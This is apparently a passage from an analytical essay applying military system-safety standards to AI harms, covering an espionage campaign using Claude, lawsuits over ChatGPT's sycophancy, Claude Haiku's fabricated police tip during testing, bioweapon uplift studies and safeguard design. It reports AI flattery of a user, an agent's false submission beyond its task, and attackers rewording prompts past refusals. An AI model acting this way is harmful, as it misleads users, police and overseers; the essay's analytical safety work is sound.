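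Someone who places intended effects outside system safety would accept that label and leave the case to security staff and the police. If unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap, the campaign could be one judged by Anthropic's intention, but not by the attackers'. The directive's treatment of spoofing supports using Anthropic's intention, because in both cases an adversary deceives a system into acting against the wishes of those responsible for it. The comparison isn't exact, because the people who deceived Claude were also its users, whereas an enemy who spoofs a missile is not its operator.

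The type of harm might also keep the campaign from counting as a mishap, regardless of whose intention decides. MIL-STD-882E lists loss of property but not theft of information, and the owner of copied data still has the data. The case is easier under Leveson's approach, because a stakeholder only has to list stolen data as a loss.

It is also hard to say whether the model worked correctly. Its failure to refuse could be called a malfunction, but it programmed well enough to be useful. Its most obvious errors hindered the attackers. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret. A more reliable model would have helped the attackers more, so an engineer who looked only for errors of this kind would have been examining what limited the harm.

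### Answers that pleased the user

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

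OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said that no system can be perfect.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI pursued growth and money despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. It alleges that the company foresaw harm, much as an army knows that guns damage hearing. The states don't accuse OpenAI of wanting its users hurt. If knowing about a harm were the same as intending it, then the better OpenAI understood the alleged injuries, the less likely they would be to count as mishaps, which would be a perverse result for a safety standard.

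Florida's complaint alleges two kinds of fault. In some places it alleges that ChatGPT doesn't work. It cites a study in which two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to an AI system, which correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Elsewhere it alleges that ChatGPT works as OpenAI designed it, and calls its tendency to agree with users "a design feature." One example is a man who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that he had made a mathematical discovery. A former safety researcher who reviewed the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

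If Florida is right about the design, the flattery is correct operation and the bad medical advice is a malfunction. A reader who limits hazards to malfunctions would count only the medical advice. Both would count under the narrower exclusion, which leaves out only intended effects, and under the view that unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap. Under Leveson's approach, injured users are obvious stakeholders, and the losses could include some that MIL-STD-882E does not list, such as the poor tax advice and weakened critical thinking that the states also allege.

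Some incidents in the complaints don't fit this description because they concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare violent attacks. Those users wanted the harm, so the espionage analysis applies to them. Suicide is harder to classify because the user is also the person harmed. A safety team that classed a death during a mental health crisis as intended, and therefore outside its work, would be relying on the word "unintentional" in the kind of case where it helps least.

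A court can decide the states' claim that OpenAI deceived consumers without settling whether anybody intended an injury, because the claim depends largely on what OpenAI told consumers and how the product behaved.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages had a tip form.

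According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions." The tip mentioned seeing someone who matched "the description," although the page contained no description of a suspect.

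In this case it doesn't matter whose intention counts, because Anthropic was developer, deployer and user at once, and it didn't want the police to receive false information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among forms that Claude submitted when it should not have.

It is uncertain whether the event was planned. Anthropic planned for the model to choose its own tasks and perform them on real websites, and submitting a form broke none of these rules unless a false tip counts as destructive. But nobody planned this particular submission. The howitzer crew knows roughly what each shot will do, while the people running this test had left the choice of action to the system. An agent's general activity can be planned even when nearly all of its specific actions are not.

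The harm was slight. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay unacceptable. Nobody suffered any harm on the standard's list, so there was no mishap. There was arguably a hazard, because a more plausible tip could have sent officers after an innocent person, and somebody could have been hurt in the arrest.

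That reasoning fits both the view that excludes only intended effects and the view that counts unintended harm from correct operation. A reader who requires a malfunction would first have to decide whether an agent malfunctions when it does something foolish that its instructions allow. In Leveson's terms, Claude provided an action in a context where it should not have, so nobody has to decide whether it malfunctioned. But the police and the victim's family would have to be counted as stakeholders, and a team planning an internal test might not think of them.

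Anthropic responded by briefing the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. Bot Mutiny reported that the company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. While access stays off, this is close to the standard's preferred measure of removing the hazard through design.

### A correct answer and a stranger

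Novak, a reporter for Gizmodo, asked several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years, with a warning that it couldn't verify whether the number was still active. The number seems to have come from a public document, a request for government records that Novak had made in 2016. ChatGPT also gave the address in that document. Novak had since given up the number and moved, and nobody was harmed.

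A correct answer can lead to harm. Suppose the phone number had been current. A reader with a question about an article asks the model for the number and calls. The owner has lent the phone to a friend, who is driving, reaches for it and crashes. This part is invented, but it requires no error by the model or ill will from anybody, and the reader doesn't know the friend exists.

Neither the developer nor the user wanted the crash, so it was unintentional regardless of whose intention decides. It is one of the clearer cases of a mishap if unintended harm from correct operation counts as one. Someone who excludes intended effects from mishaps has no reason to exclude the crash, unless they also require a malfunction. If they do, the crash is neither an accident nor misuse.

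Leveson's method would include the injury as a loss, but it might not lead an analyst to foresee this particular crash. The analyst would more likely identify the hazard as the service revealing private contact details, probably with harassment in mind. Still, a constraint against revealing private numbers would have prevented the call. An engineer could record the same hazard under the standard, because a hazard can be worth controlling even if the list of its causal factors is incomplete.

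Taking the cases together, the choice of reference person matters in only some of them:

| If the intention that counts is | Espionage campaign | State suits, as alleged | False tip | Crash after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| The user's | Intended | Unintended for bad medical advice, intended for violent attacks | Unintended | Unintended |
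| Anybody's | Intended | The same as for the user's | Unintended | Unintended |
| The person harmed's | Unintended | Unintended, except perhaps in suicides | Unintended | Unintended |

The last row can't be what the drafters meant, because it would make the target's death in (a) a mishap. The first three rows lead to different classifications only when a user wants to do harm. A safety team could therefore postpone deciding whose intention counts for most ordinary failures and harmful side effects, but not for the dangerous requests that worry AI developers most.

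### How current rules define an incident

Lawmakers and international bodies have had to define AI incidents without a commander whose intention they could refer to. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition that covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

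The OECD lists use separately from malfunction, so its definition of an AI incident includes harm from systems that work correctly. The definition applies whether or not the harm was intended, because malicious use is still use. All the harmful cases above could qualify, including the espionage campaign if it violated rights protected by law. The false tip would fit better under the OECD's separate term "AI hazard," which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

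People applying the definition may still describe harm in terms of malfunction. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the organization's incident monitor that doesn't represent its official view, reports that the chatbot was asked for a train company's contact details and gave out a private person's number instead. The entry classes this as a malfunction that violated privacy. If somebody had asked for that person's number and received it, the chatbot would not have malfunctioned, but the loss of privacy could have been the same.

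The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intention. The Act doesn't say what counts as an incident other than a malfunction, but "incident" would be redundant if it covered only malfunctions, so the better reading includes harm from a system that worked as designed.

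The Act's other term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse," does depend on intention. It means use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The provider specifies the intended purpose, so the provider's intention is the one that counts. However, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Unlike the definition in ISO's standard for automated driving, the Act's definition doesn't expressly exclude people who mean to cause harm.

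California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, takes a third route and lists events. A "critical safety incident" can be:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about,
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

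California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such help does harm because it is correct, and the person who receives it probably wants the harm. California's definition therefore includes deaths that the word "unintentional" would exclude from MIL-STD-882E.

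Yet probably none of the four cases above would qualify, even if every model involved were large enough for the law to apply. The espionage campaign caused no reported deaths or damage on that scale. The deaths alleged in the claims against OpenAI happened in separate incidents, and the false tip deceived the police, not the developer. In the invented crash, the phone number came from a public document, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

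The third event on SB 53's list is loss of control, but that entry doesn't specify whose control must be lost. During the espionage campaign, the attackers largely controlled what Claude did, while Anthropic had lost control of how people were using it.

| Term | Does it reach harm from correct operation? | Whose intention matters? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes, through "use" | Nobody's |
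| EU, serious incident | Probably, through "incident" | Nobody's |
| EU, reasonably foreseeable misuse | Yes, as a risk to assess beforehand | The provider's, limited by what is foreseeable |
| California, critical safety incident | Yes, but mostly above a very high threshold | Nobody's expressly, though "control" raises a similar question |

### If the usage policy decided

A developer could try to settle this question with its usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model. If the policy forbids every harmful use, the developer intended none of the harm, and one could argue that its intention should count because it controls the design.

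This has the advantage of naming a reference person, as the directive on autonomous weapons does, and anyone can look up what that person has declared. It would also stop a safety team from setting aside the espionage campaign on the ground that the attackers wanted it. If the harm were on the standard's list, engineers would have to assess the risk and an official would have to accept whatever risk remained.

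But practically every listed harm would then count as unintentional, and so as a mishap, because companies don't say they want their customers to hurt people. The result would resemble Leveson's approach, but without the step in which stakeholders decide which losses matter. Similarly, if a howitzer's manufacturer wrote in the manual that nobody may injure anyone with the gun, the target's death in (a) would be a mishap. An army with standing orders to spare civilians could call a deliberate massacre by one of its commanders an accident.

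A company's policy is also poor evidence of what it expects. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in that state alone, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states describe the app's age classification as part of a façade of safety. If these allegations are true, OpenAI could hardly treat harm to a ten-year-old as unexpected just because its terms excluded children that young.

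The European definition partly solves this problem because intended purpose includes the uses a provider describes in its promotional materials as well as in its instructions. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing health care. Under the European definition, a company that advertised a model for that purpose would have trouble calling medical questions misuse, whatever its policy said.

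Some customers also want to use a model to do lawful harm. If an army licenses one to help choose targets, a policy against all harmful use contradicts the contract. The developer has to make an exception, and engineers must again ask what each use is for and whom the customer intends to hurt.

Finally, a team that treats forbidden use as misuse and leaves misuse to others can take a harm off its list once the developer forbids the use that causes it, while a team that counts whatever the developer didn't intend as a mishap has to add that harm. Unless a regulator or customer has already decided whose intention counts, a company can choose whichever reading gives its safety team less to do.

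## Whether the standard's risk ratings can be applied to harmful AI capabilities

On the more demanding reading, deaths that a model's users intend still count as mishaps because the developer didn't want them. A developer who takes this reading needs its engineers to give the hazard a severity and a probability. One example is a public general-purpose model that gives expert help to somebody who wants to build a mass-casualty weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues rated a similar hazard for Codex, but with severity categories they had rewritten. The ratings below are unofficial and use the standard's own tables.

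### One death or a million

Severity is easy to assign because one possible death is enough for category 1, the highest. A weapon that could kill a million people therefore gets the same category as a shell that could kill one.

This can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its operator, and a model has a 1 in 2 million chance of helping someone kill a million people. The machine's risk is rated 1C (High) and the model's 1E (Medium). Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the machine and 0.5 for the model, which is 500 times as many. An acquisition executive would have to accept the machine's risk, while a program manager could accept the model's.

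The cap on severity matters little for a howitzer, because one gun accident can kill only a limited number of people. A program could also add categories for a thousand deaths and a million deaths, with the formal approval that the Department of Defense requires for changes to the tables.

The probability scale would then need extending too. Level E covers everything below one in a million, so 1 in 2 million and 1 in 2 billion get the same letter. According to *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner's briefing on early drafts of the standard, a committee chose the numbers. One in a million came from the munitions world and seemed "unapproachable." The committee went straight there from 1 in 1,000 because it didn't have enough levels to go down tenfold each time. One in a million may be unapproachable for a single shell, but if a service answers a million questions a day, an event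 with that chance per question happens about once a day.

### A probability that depends on attackers

Engineers could estimate the probability of a mishap with the howitzer shell from the rate of fuze defects. They have no comparable rate for the model, because it can cause harm without a defect, and how often it does depends on whether and when people decide to attack.

An engineer can still assume some numbers. Suppose the exposure is one year of public service, and an attempt means that somebody who wants to cause mass casualties asks the model for help and gets it. Suppose also that each attempt has a chance *q* of 5 in 10 million of leading to an attack that would not have happened without the model. If there are *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is roughly *nq* when *nq* is small. The figures are invented, and the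 levels come from the example bands in the standard's appendix.

| Attempts in a year | Chance of at least one added attack | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 10 million | 1E | Medium |
| 100 | 5 in 100,000 | 1D | Serious |
| 5,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1C | High |

All three rows describe the same model and differ only in the guess about attackers. That guess determines whether a program manager or an acquisition executive has to accept the risk. Within level D, though, any guess from 3 to 2,000 attempts gives the same code.

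The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100. If 5,000 attackers each tried once, about 50 would get help, and the code would fall from 1C to 1D. But attackers, unlike a fuze, can search for conditions the testers missed. A refused attacker can reword the request. If each rewording has a separate 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance of success, and one who succeeds can tell the others which wording worked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep the risk of this kind of misuse low but can't guarantee it, given "continually adaptive attackers."

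The standard offers two ways to rate a risk without failure rates. One is to use the verbal descriptions of the levels. An engineer who judges an attack "unlikely, but possible" would assign it level D, which gives a Serious risk. That judgment is defensible, but another engineer could consider the same attack too unlikely to expect, which is level E, and the standard provides no way to settle the disagreement.

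The standard's rules for software offer another way to rate risk, which leaves likelihood out of the first assessment. Engineers combine severity with the software's degree of control to determine how much analysis and testing it needs. This would suit a model whose dangers nobody can put a frequency on, but a model that only gives advice controls nothing, so the rules would probably require less testing for it than for an autopilot, even though it could contribute to far more deaths. An AI agent that ordered materials or ran laboratory equipment would rank higher than a model that only gives advice.

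### Removing the hazard or guarding it

Engineers don't need a probability to use the standard's order of preference for reducing risk. The table unofficially applies this order to the measures AI developers use.

| Step in the standard | Measure for a model | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the mass of text from which a model first learns | Anything the filter missed or a user supplies |
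| Alter the design | Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | The knowledge itself |
| Add engineered features | Output classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers | Whatever gets past the classifier, or everything if it is off |
| Warn | Monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious use | Help the model has already given |
| Rely on procedures and training | Usage policies and rules for staff | Anyone who ignores them |

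O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For some of the models, they first used a multi-stage filter to remove text about biology with dangerous uses from the training data. They then attacked the models by training them further on such text, to see how easily the models could learn what the filter had removed.

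The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods applied after pretraining, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

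In the standard's terms, filtering did not eliminate the hazard, because Level F requires a mishap to be impossible and a filtered model with access to search could still help an attacker. Filtering is closer to a design change that makes the mishap less likely. The models were also small, so this experiment can't rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had learned.

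The Department of Defense adds a rule that no amount of "doctrine, training, warning, caution," or protective equipment can move a hazard to level F, which is for hazards that are no longer present. A usage policy is doctrine, so it can't move a hazard to that level. "Training" here means training people, so the rule doesn't cover refusal training, which changes the product. Refusal training still doesn't qualify for level F, because a model that declines to share its knowledge still has it.

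The order of preference matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download. People who run their own copy can leave out the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and further training can undo refusals. If the developer didn't filter the training data, the license terms are almost the only safeguard left. The standard warns against relying on procedures alone for a category 1 hazard, and releasing an open model trained on unfiltered data comes close to doing so.

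Companies that keep their model weights private rely heavily on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such a broad block stops most biologists as well as many attackers.

Classifiers can also be off without anybody noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to verify that each measure is in place and works, and to record how they checked. Data filtering is less prone to this lapse because nobody can accidentally switch it off after the model is trained. But engineers can update a classifier on the day a new attack appears, so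 an AI developer would be unwise to treat the standard's ranking as a reason to use only one of the two.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies have their own frameworks for these hazards, based on thresholds for what a model can do. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In this respect, Anthropic's thresholds are more informative than the standard's severity scale.

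Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025.

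Neither company assigns a probability in the standard's sense. OpenAI comes nearest when it chooses what to track, because one of its five criteria is that the danger be plausible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. After that, it assesses what the model can do. In 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, which expresses uncertainty about a capability without estimating how likely an attack is.

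Anthropic does describe risk in terms of likelihood. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm," but it does not quantify "significantly." Its periodic Risk Reports also rate the remaining danger in words. A blogger's reading of the latest report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that two ratings had worsened but none was above "low." Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, found that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than AI systems that pursue their own goals.

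In MIL-STD-882E's terms, when a model passes a capability threshold, the engineers have found a hazard. Thresholds are practical because a company can test what its model can do, but not how many people will want to misuse it. But a threshold doesn't show when the safeguards are good enough. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version leaves it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would suffice. A probability, if anyone could estimate one, would at least show how much a safeguard had achieved.

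### What an uplift study can detect

Developers try to measure part of that probability with uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large uplift study that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. In it, 527 people with limited education in the relevant science wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and used the model to improve it the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model's help.

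Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if the model raised a score by at least 10 percent of its range, the difference was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological plans qualified. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its content filters, and the model no longer met the criteria in a second test.

Some of the scores were estimates of the chance of success, from 0 to 100 percent. On those scores, the threshold for material uplift (10 percent of the range) is ten percentage points. That is a probability of 1 in 10, where the standard's level A begins. A model could add five points to an attacker's chance of success, enough for level B and a High risk per attempt, without reaching that threshold. A negative result from such a study is therefore evidence against large effects, but it can't place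 a hazard at level D or E.

Gupta and colleagues also asked how likely the plans made with the model were to succeed, which is closer to what the standard requires. For the biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent. Operational experts, who knew about terrorism, policing or military work, put it at 19.6 percent. If the exposure is a single attempt, these figures give codes of 1B and 1A, both High, whereas the invented figures above gave 1E. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts rated the plan's whole chance of success and the invented figure covers only what the model adds.

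The historical record is more consistent with the technical experts' view. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Plotters used the agent in 23 of them, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. If each plot had a 19.6 percent chance of causing that many, about 17 should have done so. If the chance were 2.6 percent, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the 89 did. These plots are almost the only data available, though they may be a poor guide to future plotters with better tools.

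Amazon compared the lower of the two estimates with a limit of 4 percent, which it had derived from the same 89 plots. The biological plans passed, but they would have failed if Amazon had used the operational experts' figure. A limit of 4 percent per attempt is itself level B, so a model could pass Amazon's test with a risk that would be rated High under the standard.

Gupta and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks, and only Amazon's has an explicit criterion for how reliably a model's help leads to a working weapon. Amazon therefore rates the probability of success once somebody has decided to attack, but doesn't estimate how many people will decide to.

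Other studies report uplift as a multiple. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to learn a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. About half could use AI models, with the safety classifiers off. In that group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 percent of those with just the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

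The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A review that compares the two studies, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, which are well behind current ones, so their figures are more likely to understate than overstate the help available now.

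The standard's codes would often not show a fourfold increase in the chance of a successful attack, which a developer would want to know about. If a group's chance of success rose from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, the code would stay 1D, because the top of level D is a thousand times as high as the bottom. Accuracy on a test isn't the same as success in an attack, so this example only illustrates scale.

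Some developers compare their model with a competitor's instead of with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack more than a rival model, Kimi K3, would. The result was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison is meant to show how much danger a release adds when the rival is already available. MIL-STD-882E has no such test, so a howitzer whose barrel may burst gets the same risk assessment code regardless of how often other armies' guns burst.

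### Who accepts the risk

MIL-STD-882E doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation," so what counts as acceptable depends largely on who that authority is.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They are named and senior, which is consistent with the standard, but they work for the company that sells the model. In a weapons program, the contractor helps to assess the risk, and a government official accepts it.

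The Department of Defense involves more senior officials as the risk rises, but Anthropic's rule for involving others depends partly on the argument for going ahead. If that argument relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve. This check is sensible because the argument is a convenient one for the company, but a decision that accepted the same risk for other reasons would not need their approval.

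Smith explained that an acceptance is also valid only for a given configuration, set of operating conditions and environment. A howitzer may keep the same configuration for years, but a developer may give a public model a search tool, or someone else may publish a prompt that defeats its safeguards. Either could require a new decision by the authority, because the standard calls for one when evidence of a higher risk emerges after a system enters service. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap was such evidence. The blogger who read the August report noted that Anthropic revised its rating for known weapons retroactively, after the exposure.

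The user representative, who must concur in Serious and High risks, is harder to find for a harmful AI capability. This person must be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk. Once a weapon enters service, the representative comes from an organization that represents its users. This works for howitzer accidents because the crew who fire the gun are the people most likely to be hurt if it bursts.

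The users of a public model and the people it puts at risk are different groups. The users include attackers as well as biologists whose questions are blocked, and a representative who spoke for those biologists might ask for weaker safeguards. The people a weapon would kill may never have used the model. The standard's rule for tests suits this case better because it gives the role of representative to whoever is responsible for the people exposed. For a model released to the world, that would presumably mean more than one government.

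In Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to representing the people at risk. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and said it should do so next time. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. The Trust has to agree only when the argument about other companies' models plays a major role, so in other cases Anthropic can release a model without the consent of anyone who represents the people at risk.
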